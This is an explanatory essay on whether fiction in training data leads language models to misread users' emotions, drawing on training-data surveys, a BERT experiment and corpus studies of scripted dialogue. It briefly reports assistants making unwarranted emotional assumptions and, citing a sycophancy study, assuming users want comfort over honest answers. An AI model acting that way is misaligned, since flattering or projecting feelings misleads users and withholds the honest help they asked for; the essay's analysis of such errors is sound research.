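# Fiction in Training Data and How Language Models Read Human Emotion

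## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The documents they learn from include novels, scripts and fan fiction, as well as news, reference works, forum threads and ordinary conversation. Fiction writers have their own ways of showing what a character feels, and some researchers and essayists suspect that models learn these conventions and use them to interpret the people who talk to assistants. If they are right, an assistant may see hidden feelings where there are none, or miss feelings that a person shows in a less literary way.

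Suppose a woman working late asks an assistant to fix a table with a misaligned column. The assistant begins its reply by sympathizing about the late hour. She writes back, "I'm fine, just fix the table."

In a novel, a character who says that line is very likely not fine. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reprints a similar example from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*. Mia, lying in a hospital bed, tells Sean to leave and get some rest. He clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue," and answers "Fine," adding that he will be back with dinner. Mia can tell from his jaw that he does not agree, which a reader who took "Fine" at face value would miss.

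The simplest reading of the same message, sent from a desk late in the evening, is that a busy person wants a table. On this reading, she may be a little irritated by sympathy she did not ask for, but she is not hiding anything. An assistant that follows this plain reading will give her the table, whereas the novelistic reading would lead it to ask again how she is feeling. Neither reading is certain, because the odds depend on how often hurt and unhurt people write such a line.

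Taking everyone literally is not a safe rule either. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which one speaker asks whether Sarah is a good colleague and the other replies that she is always on time. A listener who hears only a remark about punctuality misses what the reply implies. Assistants need to infer such implied meanings, but it is difficult to know when a remark has one.

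### Five premises

The suspicion about fiction packs several separate statements into one:

1. Models learn much of what they know about emotion from fiction.
2. Fiction shows emotion differently from the way people express it in life.
3. Models carry that difference into conversations with users.
4. They misread users as a result.
5. The misreadings change what assistants take users to want.

Misreading someone here means drawing a conclusion about their emotion that differs from what they report feeling (their felt emotion). Felt emotion can differ from what onlookers judge the person to feel (their perceived emotion).

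Each premise can fail on its own. Novels might make up a good share of the training text but contribute little to what a model uses about emotion, if forums and recorded conversations teach the same lessons more directly. Novels might be a main source but show feeling much as people do, at least in dialogue. If they do show it differently, the model might apply that difference only to fiction. If the difference does carry over, it might affect only the assistant's own prose and not its judgment of the user. And a wrong judgment might have no practical effect. The assistant might wrongly take the late worker to be hurt but still fix the table, and she would never notice the mistake.

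A claim that depends on five premises is less likely to be true than it seems. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole claim has about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why strong evidence for one premise does little to support the claim if another premise is doubtful.

The words "as a result" in the fourth premise matter because they make it a claim about cause. Assistants do misjudge people at times. In its announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the previous version of this ChatGPT model could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions." In OpenAI's example, a user asked why they could not find love in San Francisco, and the older model began by assuring them that they were not broken, though the user had not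 suggested they were. The fourth premise describes this kind of error, but the example does not show what caused it, and OpenAI did not mention fiction. Researchers have mostly examined the premises one at a time and on different models. No study appears to have followed the whole chain, from novels in the training data to a user who does not get what they wanted.

### How an assistant learns, and what it has to infer

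Habits from novels might turn up in a conversation about a table because of how developers make an assistant. They do this in two broad stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a half-finished review by someone whose skin felt tight and flaky until she tried a new moisturizer. Anyone finishing that review would need some picture of the person writing it.

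Keeping track of people's emotions is also likely to help a model predict text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frustrated customer will phrase a reply differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story will make different choices from a calm one. The incentive to track emotion is the same for the customer and the character, because both are people in documents and the model gains by predicting either.

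Post-training uses example replies, ratings and other rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. A pretrained model given the words "I'm fine, just fix the table" might continue with the next line of a short story, because the words could appear in one. After post-training, the model is far more likely to return a table.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, say the model writes the assistant's part almost as a novelist writes a character. Developers cannot specify how that character should behave in every situation, so the model draws on what it learned about human behavior in pretraining. This is the main reason to take the third premise seriously, but it does not prove it, because developers can also train such habits out during post-training.

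Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend and feel. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate it with an unfinished sentence in which A hears that B has made other plans for the evening of their anniversary dinner. Most readers can supply "hurt" or "betrayed" for A without feeling either themselves. The late worker's message calls for the same ability but offers far fewer clues, since there is no anniversary and no narrator to explain why the evening matters.

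Appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, for instance as pleasant, expected or someone's fault. On one influential account, emotions arise from these evaluations. A woman who finds a column out of place in her table may be angry if she thinks a colleague was careless, but embarrassed if she thinks she did it herself. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (2026) presents models for analyzing emotion in text. Its work on requests to chat assistants includes two appraisals: how much control people have over an event, and how far they hold themselves responsible for it. The term helps distinguish misunderstanding what happened from a second error an assistant can make, which is to understand what happened but misjudge how the person evaluated it.

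A register is a variety of language that belongs to a setting, such as novel dialogue, work chat or counseling talk. "Fine" on a line by itself in a work chat usually approves a plan, while the same word from a client in a counseling session may lead the counselor to ask another question. Each register also has emotional conventions, which are its regular ways of signaling feeling. Sean's clenched jaw is a convention of romance. In these terms, the third premise is that models apply the emotional conventions of one register to messages from another.

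Competent readers switch registers without noticing. Van Duijn and colleagues count genre among the things that determine what an utterance means, along with the surrounding words and the social situation. So the claim about fiction requires models to be unsure or wrong about which setting they are in, not ignorant of how people talk at work.

### Three positions

People who have thought about this tend toward one of three views. More than one can be true, since a source can be both rich and slanted.

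One view is that fiction distorts a model's picture of people. Luke Nicholls, a social psychologist at City University of New York, gave the BBC a version of this view, which Kerns quotes at length in *Main Character*. Nicholls said that in fiction the main character is often at the center of events, and that an AI system may start to treat a user's life as though it were the plot of a novel. When a protagonist says "I'm fine", it has to matter, because the book is about the protagonist. Literary scholars call a culture's recurring story templates masterplots, and the journal article *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* applies the concept to conversations between chatbots and their users.

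The worry is older than chat assistants. *Empath* (2016), which describes a text-analysis tool that learned its word categories from fiction, discusses the example of guns and gloveboxes. Fictional characters often pull guns out of gloveboxes, but that is a poor reason for a tool to treat the two words as closely connected.

*the bleeding mind*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader argument. Most of what happens in life is irrelevant to what happens next, but writers leave the irrelevant parts out. A program trained to predict text will therefore learn to treat every detail as relevant. In the essay's example, Alice believes there are eggs in the fridge, while Bob privately believes there are none, or too few. Bob's thought plays no part in causing Alice's surprise when she opens the fridge, but mentioning it in a text is a clue that she is about to be surprised, and the program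 will use that clue. By the same logic, the program could treat the late worker's "I'm fine" as a planted detail, when she typed it only to get past the sympathy.

According to the essay, the selection it describes also affects non-fiction, so a model that had never seen a novel would still have the problem. Kerns also gives a cause besides literature: the user is the only other constant participant in the conversation, and everyone else appears only as the user describes them. If either point is right, the problem is real, but novels are only partly to blame.

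A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that stories contain more relevant information than life does, and that a model with enough examples of both should learn to distinguish a story about an assistant from the record of an actual session. According to the essay, a model may eventually learn such boundaries, but the misleading clues make them harder to learn. Much of the disagreement is about how well models learn to tell settings apart, which experiments could test.

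The opposite view is that fiction is among the best sources on inner life that a model has. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) argues that novels often follow the whole path from an inner state to an action and then to its social consequences, where many other kinds of writing report only the outcome. Fiction also shows what a character thinks alongside what the character says. A log of work messages may contain "I'm fine" many times without recording whether the writer was fine. Novels are one of the few kinds of text that regularly include this information, even if it is invented.

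Elkins adds that characters constantly misjudge one another and then revise their judgments, as Elizabeth Bennet does with Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*. A model trained on such books might learn to treat its first impression of a person as tentative. A skeptic could reply that in romance the revision tends to go in one direction, since the hero who seems cold turns out to have deep feelings and is hardly ever just busy.

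The case for fiction's value rests so far more on reasoning than on measurement. Roland and So write that engineers who build models commonly believe the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social life, and that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. Elkins notes that developers have clearly valued large collections of books, but the public record does not show that it was the fiction in them that helped.

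The remaining view accepts that assistants misjudge people but attributes this to something other than fiction. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) begin with a friend who asks "did I mess up" and may want either an honest answer or comfort. They argue that models assume too readily that the user wants comfort, because the models learned from conversations between humans, whereas people who ask an AI system the same question more often want an objective answer. On this account, a model could understand human conversation well and still go wrong by answering as a friend would when the user wanted information. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, though, because dialogue in novels imitates real conversation.

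Missing information is another possible explanation. Van Duijn and colleagues note that language models cannot see or hear what a human partner can, and usually have no access to earlier interactions. A colleague in the room would have seen the late worker's face and would know whether she always writes like that.

Post-training alone could also produce the behavior. If the people who rate replies prefer warm ones, a model may learn to reply warmly to everyone. The sympathetic sentence about the late hour would then involve no reading of the woman's feelings.

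## How much fiction models are trained on and what they learn from it

The first language models of the current kind learned largely from novels. In 2018 OpenAI trained the original GPT, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, entirely on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. Google trained its model BERT on BookCorpus and English Wikipedia. Based on the mixture Roland and So report, novels made up roughly a quarter of BERT's training text.

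Models today learn mostly from web pages, and stories make up only a few percent of those. "Fiction-heavy" is therefore no longer a good description of the data as a whole. It might still describe the data about what people feel, which is what matters for the first premise.

### BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built BookCorpus for a system that matched film dialogue with passages in the corresponding books. They downloaded free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks. Years later, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) found that the files contained at most 7,185 different books, not the 11,038 that the researchers had reported.

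Romance accounted for 26.1 percent of the files in BookCorpus and fantasy for 13.6 percent. A separate folder held 600 vampire books. BookCorpus had a larger share of romance than Smashwords as a whole, and it contained little nonfiction. A few prolific writers may also have had a large influence. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the most productive tenth of authors had written 59 percent of the words.

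This collection would have included many physical signs of emotion, such as clenched jaws. The first GPT was pretrained only on this collection, so anything it learned about emotion in pretraining came from popular fiction.

### What the web contains

Developers soon wanted far more text than free novels could supply. Large models now train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of this text comes from web pages, and open research projects generally get them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies pages and gives the copies away.

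*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. A large model labeled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. Creative writing made up 1.9 percent of the text.

That category covers short stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics, so the share of stories alone must be lower. But some fiction probably ended up in other categories. The classifier gave each page a single label, so a story posted in a forum thread could be labeled as a comment section. Wettig and colleagues also put film transcripts under "audio transcript", along with interviews, podcasts and court hearings.

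The classifier also made mistakes. On pages where the large model was confident, the small one agreed with it about 92 percent of the time, though only about 80 percent for the format where it did worst. Errors of that size could noticeably shift a figure as small as 1.9 percent, but they could hardly make fiction a major part of the web.

Developers usually filter web pages before training, keeping those they expect to produce a better model, and the choice of filter changes how much fiction remains. Wettig and colleagues compared two common filters. FineWeb-Edu selects pages for their educational value, while DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model.

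| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Encyclopedic and similar articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Two developers who start from the same web pages could therefore end up with shares of creative writing that differ by a factor of four. The share fell even further, to 0.3 percent, when Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of formats that would do best on two standard tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense.

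A web-trained model may learn from much more fiction than the first GPT did, even though fiction is a small share of its training data. If 1.9 percent of a trillion tokens is creative writing, that is 19 billion tokens, or around 14 billion words at the usual rate of three-quarters of a word per token. BookCorpus, the first GPT's training set, had just under one billion words, including duplicates.

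### Book collections

Many developers train models on books as well as web pages. About 15 percent of the training set for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came from two collections called Books1 and Books2, according to the news site Quartz. OpenAI has not described their contents. Outsiders guess that Books1 is Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and they know even less about Books2.

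More is known about Llama, Meta's family of models. In The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023), the writer and programmer Alex Reisner described obtaining Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train the first Llama. The files had no titles attached, so he extracted the ISBNs and looked them up, which identified more than 170,000 of the roughly 190,000 entries. About a third were fiction, including books by Zadie Smith and Stephen King and 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard.

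Roland and So cite this count after writing that analyses of Llama's training data reveal a "massive preponderance" of fiction. The count does not support that claim, because it gives a share of book titles, and books were a minority of the data. Common Crawl made up about two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), issued in a lawsuit that several authors brought against Meta. The remaining third included Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site, as well as two book collections, Books3 and Project Gutenberg. Even if books had filled that entire third and a third of their text had been fiction, fiction would have made up only about 11 percent of the data, and the real figure must have been well below that.

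Meta's staff were nonetheless eager for books, which one employee called the "best resources we can think of." According to the court record, books are useful because they are long, keep to one style and structure, and use good grammar, all of which helps a model handle long inputs. These reasons have little to do with emotion, so a developer can want novels without caring what the characters feel.

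Later models probably had access to larger collections. The Atlantic (2025) reported that when Meta's staff began work on Llama 3, they looked for licensed books, found the terms unattractive, and considered pirated copies instead. Developers have also trained AI on film and television writing, which the magazine has made searchable. Institutional Books is a newer and fully legal source. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* describes it as about a million public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, with 248 billion tokens of text. Because these books are mostly old, any novels among them would portray feelings according to the conventions of earlier periods.

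### What is unknown about closed models

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish what is in their training data. The best evidence about the books used to train a closed model comes from another lawsuit, in which three authors sued Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Its engineers then picked subsets of this library to train different versions of Claude.

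Some of that training text was certainly fiction. One of the three authors, Andrea Bartz, writes novels, and at least one of her novels went through every stage of the process, including training. The judge wrote that Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly, above all for good writing but also for qualities such as "captivating fictional narratives". On a motion of this kind, a judge draws doubtful inferences in favor of the party opposing it, here the authors, so this description may lean toward their view.

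The proportion of fiction remains unknown. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the contents of its data mixes but withdrew it in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when the judge ruled in June. The ruling also covers only models from before that date.

Newer disclosures have added little. In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released a model with a short document about its training data. The document refers to "publicly available content obtained from the open internet" and to datasets from third parties. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found almost nothing of interest in it.

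Outsiders can also test closed models directly. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) asked GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini about books inside and outside Books3 to see whether access to the pirated text affected their answers. A test like this can suggest that a model has learned from a particular novel, but it can't show what share of the training text was novels.

### Where the descriptions of inner life are

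If most training text has nothing to do with feelings, fiction's share of the text that describes what people think and feel would be a more useful figure than its share of the whole. A model learns very little about hurt or embarrassment from a product page or a software manual.

No one has measured that directly, but Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, come closest. They studied Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. They scored about 13 million short passages on features of narrative and averaged the scores for each of 3.7 million documents. Three of the features concern inner life:

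- Focalization is how far a passage presents events through one person's perspective.
- Internal emotion is how central a person's feelings are. A visible sign such as a gesture counts, and direct access to the feeling counts for more.
- Internal cognition is how central a person's thoughts, reasons and wishes are.

These features tend to occur together, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Text that takes someone's point of view usually also reports their thoughts and feelings.

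Such text is uncommon. Scores for all three features cluster near the bottom of the scale, even though Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled narrative passages from Dolma. Because of that oversampling, their results cannot be used to estimate how much of Dolma is narrative.

Narrative is also much broader than fiction. Creative writing scored high on focalization, but so did personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. Among Dolma's sources, the forum site Reddit scored high along with Project Gutenberg. In one sample passage, the writer walks into an interview room and finds a panel twice the expected size, and their hands start to shake. Johnson and colleagues present the passage as typical of first-person web narratives, and it shows that descriptions of bodily signs of fear also appear outside novels.

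Suppose that creative writing describes inner states ten times as often as all other text does. It would then supply about 16 percent of such descriptions if it made up 1.9 percent of the corpus, and about 36 percent if it made up 5.4 percent. Now suppose that blogs and comment sections describe inner states half as often as creative writing does, and everything else a tenth as often. Because blogs and comments make up 31 percent of the unfiltered text, the 16 percent figure falls to about 8 percent. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that creative writing's contribution depends heavily on how much people reveal about themselves in blogs and comment sections.

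Counting descriptions treats them all as equal, which they may not be. A blogger usually describes only their own mind, while a novelist can follow several people who each know only part of what the others are thinking. Elkins argues that even biographies tend not to offer this. Novels also tend to reveal what a character really felt, so fiction could matter more than its share of emotional text suggests.

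### What novels changed in BERT

To find out what a model learns from novels, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT on two billion words each. They trained the Wiki Model only on Wikipedia, and the Full Model on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, which they had collected from Smashwords to reproduce BookCorpus.

BERT is trained to predict a hidden word in a passage from the words on both sides of it. Roland and So used the same task to compare the two copies, testing them on Wikipedia articles and novels that neither had seen in training.

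On Wikipedia, the Wiki Model guessed the hidden word correctly 65 percent of the time and the Full Model 63 percent. On the novels, the Wiki Model was correct 54 percent of the time and the Full Model 66 percent. Replacing a quarter of the encyclopedia with fiction therefore reduced accuracy slightly on encyclopedia text and increased it considerably on fiction. Roland and So put the improvement on novels at 1.03 bits per word, which means that the Full Model's uncertainty about each hidden word was, on average, about half the Wiki Model's.

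The Full Model did slightly worse on Wikipedia overall but consistently better on a couple of dozen words. Many were pronouns, such as "you," "she," "him" and "them." The list also included "know" and "want," the body word "eyes," dialogue words such as "say" and "asks," and words for possibilities such as "could" and "would." The model did worse on personal names, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words where its performance dropped most.

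Roland and So conclude that fiction improved the model's ability to track people through a text. A pronoun makes sense only if the reader remembers who is being discussed, whereas a name in an encyclopedia refers to someone outside the text. The conclusion is plausible, and notably the benefit carried over from novels to encyclopedia articles. But it is harder to explain this way why the model also improved on "scorer" and the signs for the pound and the euro, which have no obvious connection with characters.

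Next, Roland and So had the models produce sentences by repeatedly hiding and replacing words. The Wiki Model wrote about elections, chart positions and a bird that "builds a dummy nest." About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, as in "wait. our man died?", and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. Roughly three-quarters of its sentences therefore read like fiction, though novels made up only a quarter of its training text. The sample was only fifty sentences, and the unusual way of generating them may have affected these proportions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a source's influence on a model matches its share of the data.

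The last part of the study is the most relevant to emotion. Roland and So ranked passages from the unseen novels by how much the fiction training had improved the model's predictions, and read the top passage from each of fifty authors. One was the scene in which Mia notices Sean's clenched jaw.

All fifty passages had more than one character. Nearly all included at least one man and one woman, and nearly all came at a turning point or climax, such as a fight, a sex scene, a first meeting, or the discovery of a clue. Typically one character judged the situation and conveyed that judgment to the others through a facial expression or body language. Novels therefore helped most with passages in which people read one another's intentions from faces and bodies when a lot was at stake.

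This is the best evidence so far that a model learns something specific from how novelists present feelings. For several reasons, it supports only a narrow version of the first premise.

A model can fill in a blank correctly without understanding the character. If it was trained on the phrase "clenched his jaw" often enough, it can supply "jaw" without working out that Sean wants to stay at the hospital. Roland and So tested only whether BERT could predict the words that authors use in scenes where characters interact, which does not establish their claim that BERT learned how characters' intentions shape those interactions.

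Another reason for doubt is that Roland and So report no comparable count for passages picked at random from the same books. Popular novels are full of couples and crises, so many random passages would probably have shown some of the same features.

Wikipedia articles contain very little conversation and hardly any "you," so a model might improve on the same pronouns, and on "know" and "want," if its extra 500 million words came from Reddit or recorded phone calls instead of fiction. The experiment shows what fiction adds to Wikipedia, whereas a modern model has already learned from an enormous amount of informal writing before a developer adds novels.

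BERT is also an old, small model that never went through post-training. No real people took part in the study, so it included no message like the late worker's, where the writer could say afterward how she had felt.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the National Library of Norway, reports a similar comparison on larger models. The researchers took a model with seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and continued its training on nine different selections of books and newspapers. Nonfiction books raised its average score on a set of Norwegian language tests by 3.22 percent. Fiction books were the only selection that lowered the score, by 1.40 percent, but they also made the model's writing more varied.

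This finding challenges some engineers' belief that fiction covers all of social life. The amount of text may partly explain the result. The fiction selection was less than half the size of the nonfiction one, so in the same number of training steps the model would have gone through the novels more times. Fiction also had few chances to help on the tests, which covered skills such as translation, summarizing, grammar and general knowledge. The closest they came to emotion was deciding whether a professional review was positive or negative. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests where fiction might be useful, such as tests of plot understanding.

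## How novels and scripts show emotion, compared with ordinary talk

Characters in films and television series express feelings more than people do in recorded conversations. Linguists have found this repeatedly by counting words in transcripts and subtitles. This supports the second premise, that fiction shows emotion differently from life. The same studies found that scripted dialogue resembles real talk in most other respects. They cover only what characters say aloud, whereas a novelist can also describe a face or report a thought.

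### *Friends* and recorded conversation

The linguist Paulo Quaglio compared the American sitcom *Friends* with real conversation. He used transcripts of every episode from the first nine seasons, about 590,000 words, and about four million words of recorded conversation. Because the two collections differed in size, he compared how often each feature occurred per million words. Sams (2010) summarizes the results in *The Sitcom 'Friends' vs. Natural Conversation*, a review of Quaglio's book.

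Quaglio scored both collections on a scale that separates personal talk from informational writing. Words like "I" and "you", present-tense verbs and verbs such as "think" and "feel" raise the score, while nouns and long words lower it. *Friends* averaged 34.4, only slightly below the 35.3 for face-to-face conversation, but its scores varied much less. Most of the show's conversations take place in a coffee house or one of two apartments, and they are mainly about friendship, dating and sex.

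Quaglio found larger differences in particular kinds of language. Most of the emotional markers he counted, including slang such as "freak out", were more frequent in *Friends* than in real conversation. The characters also swore more often overall, although prime-time television rules kept out the two swear words most common in real conversation. They used fewer vague expressions, such as "kind of" and "might", and talked less about past events.

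Quaglio attributed the show's lack of vague language to its audience. Two friends can leave things unsaid because they share a background, but millions of viewers do not share it and cannot ask what a character meant. He attributed the emotional language to how close the six characters are. When discussing the show's informal style, he also noted that comparing it with talk among close friends might have given a different result. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how close the speakers are rather than a difference between fiction and life.

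Researchers disagree about whether scripted characters use more intensifiers than real speakers do. These emotional markers are words, such as "really" and "so", that strengthen an adjective. Tagliamonte and Roberts (2005), in *So Weird; So Cool; So Innovative*, found that the characters in *Friends* intensify adjectives at almost the same overall rate as real speakers of English. A count per million words could still be higher in scripts, because it also rises when characters use more adjectives that invite a "so".

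Quaglio (2008), in *Television dialogue and natural conversation*, judged the show accurate enough to serve as a model of conversation for English learners. But Bednarek (2020), in *The Sydney Corpus of Television Dialogue*, quotes his warning that the results "should not be (and are not meant to be) generalized" to television dialogue as a whole.

### Other series and films

In one study, Monika Bednarek, a linguist at the University of Sydney, compared 32 episodes from seven television series, including crime, medical drama and comedy, with the spoken part of the American National Corpus. According to Reichelt and Durham, in *Adjective Intensification as a Means of Characterization*, she confirmed Quaglio's result that television dialogue is close to natural conversation but more emotional. The emotional language was common to different series and genres.

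In another study she compared *Gilmore Girls*, a comedy-drama about a mother and daughter, with unscripted English and with five episodes from each of ten other series. Television dialogue was again more emotional, less vague and less narrative than natural talk. *Friends* is therefore unlikely to be unusual among American series.

Films show much the same pattern. Levshina (2017), in *Online film subtitles as a corpus*, compared the English subtitles of 57 films (about 518,000 words) with informal conversations recorded in Britain and the United States (about 356,000 words). Over half of the films were originally in French or another language besides English.

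Raw counts would be misleading because the subtitles contain more words, so Levshina used odds ratios. The odds of a phrase are the number of times it occurs divided by the total number of times all other phrases of the same length occur. The odds ratio is the phrase's odds in subtitles divided by its odds in conversation. A ratio of 1 means the phrase is equally common in both, and a ratio of 5 means its odds are five times as high in subtitles. Levshina left out words concentrated in a few films, such as characters' names.

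| Word or phrase | Times in subtitles | Times in conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| promise | 94 | 3 | 20.4 |
| secret | 85 | 3 | 18.4 |
| crazy | 136 | 6 | 15.9 |
| I'm sorry | 216 | 27 | 5.5 |
| I love you | 99 | 13 | 5.2 |
| I'm afraid | 47 | 7 | 4.4 |
| I mean I | 2 | 64 | 0.027 |
| mm | 35 | 1,442 | 0.018 |
| and I said | 2 | 121 | 0.014 |

Film characters also say "I want you" and "I need to" more than real speakers do. Levshina suggests this is because such phrases reveal what characters feel and intend, which moves the plot along and helps viewers identify with them. "And I said" is more typical of conversation because people often retell what happened to them, while a film can show it.

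Some of these counts exaggerate the emotional difference. "I'm sorry" and "I'm afraid" are often just polite, and Levshina found more politeness and more greetings in films generally. She suggests that film characters keep meeting and parting, while the people in the recordings mostly knew each other and stayed in one place. "Tape" was one of the words most typical of the conversations, which shows that the speakers knew they were being recorded. People may be less willing to say "I love you" when they know someone will transcribe it.

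Overall, the subtitles were still more like conversation than any other kind of English Levshina tested. Word frequencies in subtitles of English-language films had a correlation of 0.95 with those in British conversation and 0.93 with those in American conversation. The correlations with samples of written fiction were lower, at 0.70 for British and 0.82 for American texts. Findings about film dialogue may therefore not hold for novels.

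In *The TV and Movies corpora*, Davies (2021) describes two much larger collections of subtitles, one with 325 million words from 75,000 television episodes and another with 200 million words from 25,000 films. In British television from the 1980s and 1990s, he found "my God" 2.4 times as often per million words as in recordings of British speech from the same period, and "don't leave" 2.7 times as often. But about half of those recordings come from settings such as courtrooms, classrooms and sermons, where hardly anyone would beg someone to stay, so the difference from private conversation could be smaller.

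### Changes over time

The linguist Valentin Werner used the North American parts of these collections to study how film and television language has changed since the early 20th century. Most of the emotional and informal expressions he tested became more frequent. The Sydney Corpus Lab's announcement of his work, *New special issue on Corpus approaches to telecinematic language*, mentions areas of stability as well as change.

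Censorship may account for part of the increase. Davies points out that many words typical of recent films may have been just as common in earlier speech, but censorship kept them off the screen. Emotional words also go in and out of fashion. "Delighted", "fond" and "dreadful" were at least ten times as frequent in films from the 1930s to the 1960s as in those from the 1990s onward, while the reverse was true of "creepy", "scary" and "pissed".

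"Fiction" is therefore too broad a label to predict which signals of feeling a model has learned.

### What writers leave out

Real conversation is full of small responses that show someone is listening, such as "mm", "yeah" and "okay". *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (Pilán, Prévot and colleagues, 2023) compared how often these occur in film subtitles and in spontaneous talk across eight languages. In English, 40 to 50 percent of spontaneous utterances contained a feedback word, compared with 10 to 20 percent of subtitle utterances. Subtitles also had a larger share of negative responses and requests for clarification.

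A second method gave less uniform results. Pilán and colleagues trained a program to label the function of each utterance. In four of the languages, it found listening signals at least about three times as often in real talk as in subtitles. The gap was smaller in Hungarian, Italian and Chinese, and in Norwegian the subtitles had slightly more. However, the program was trained only on English phone calls and was run on machine translations of the other languages.

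Subtitlers cause some of the loss because they have to fit dialogue into a small space. Levshina cites a Woody Allen film whose Spanish subtitles omit as much as 40 percent of the speech. But linguists working from full transcripts of films and series also found fewer hesitations and listening signals than in real talk, so much of the difference must come from the scripts.

Scripted exchanges are also short. *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations* (Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,104 film conversations with 1,655 video chats between strangers. The film conversations averaged 14 utterances and 156 words, even though the study excluded those with fewer than ten utterances. The video chats averaged 191 utterances and 5,563 words. The strangers may have talked longer because they had agreed to take part in a study, but people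 do not usually settle a matter and end the conversation within 14 utterances.

Pilán and colleagues point out that listening signals and hesitations are rare in scripts unless they contribute to the plot. Screenwriters cut the rest because they do nothing for the story. In real talk, "mm" usually means only that someone is listening. If a screenwriter leaves an "mm" in, the viewer has reason to think the character is bored or hiding something.

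This selection can mislead a reader even when every line on the page is true to life. Suppose people say "I'm fine" a hundred times, and five of those times they are hiding hurt. A novelist uses four of those five and only two of the other ninety-five, so four of the six times someone says "I'm fine" in the novel, they are hiding hurt. These numbers are invented, but they show how selection alone could raise the share of hidden hurt from 5 percent in life to 67 percent on the page.

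The novel's 67 percent is useful for predicting the next line of that novel, but a model that applied it to work chats would infer hurt too often.

The LessWrong essay *the bleeding mind* argues that non-fiction is selective too. People rarely write forum posts about evenings when they said they were fine and really were.

Pilán and colleagues also had language models write dialogues. The feedback in these dialogues was much closer to that in subtitles than to that in spontaneous talk, in both amount and kind. This is evidence that the models of that time wrote conversation as a screenwriter would. It doesn't show whether they also interpreted a real person's messages that way, which is what the third premise is about.

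### Five emotional conventions

Fiction has to make feelings clear to its audience. A film character says "I love you" or "I'm scared" partly because the audience cannot ask what the character feels, and a novelist can have the narrator name the feeling. The word counts support this convention most strongly, at least in film and television dialogue.

Prose has no actors, so novelists also describe the bodily signs a viewer would see. Such a sign works only if readers agree on its meaning. Romance readers know that a clenched jaw like Sean's means suppressed disagreement, and that white knuckles usually mean fear or strain. In real life, a man may clench his jaw because he is concentrating or has a toothache. A model reading typed messages can't see the person's body, so it could apply this convention only by treating something else as the sign, such as a short reply or a full stop.

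Characters often deny a feeling in a way that reveals it. Readers get the pleasure of working something out, and they learn more than another character knows. They normally need other clues to see through the denial. Readers doubt Sean's "Fine" because his jaw has already shown them what he thinks. The late worker who wrote "I'm fine, just fix the table" gave no such clue, so her message is weak evidence of hurt even by the standards of a novel. Word counts cannot test this convention, because the words "I'm fine" are the same whether or not they are true.

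Strong emotion in fiction tends to come at turning points. Anger makes a character leave, or fear makes her tell the truth, and the feeling explains what happens next. Roland and So identified the passages that fiction training had helped most, and nearly all were of this kind. Levshina's subtitles also contained many questions that challenge another character, which help build conflict. In ordinary life, people are often irritable because they slept badly, and the mood may lead to nothing.

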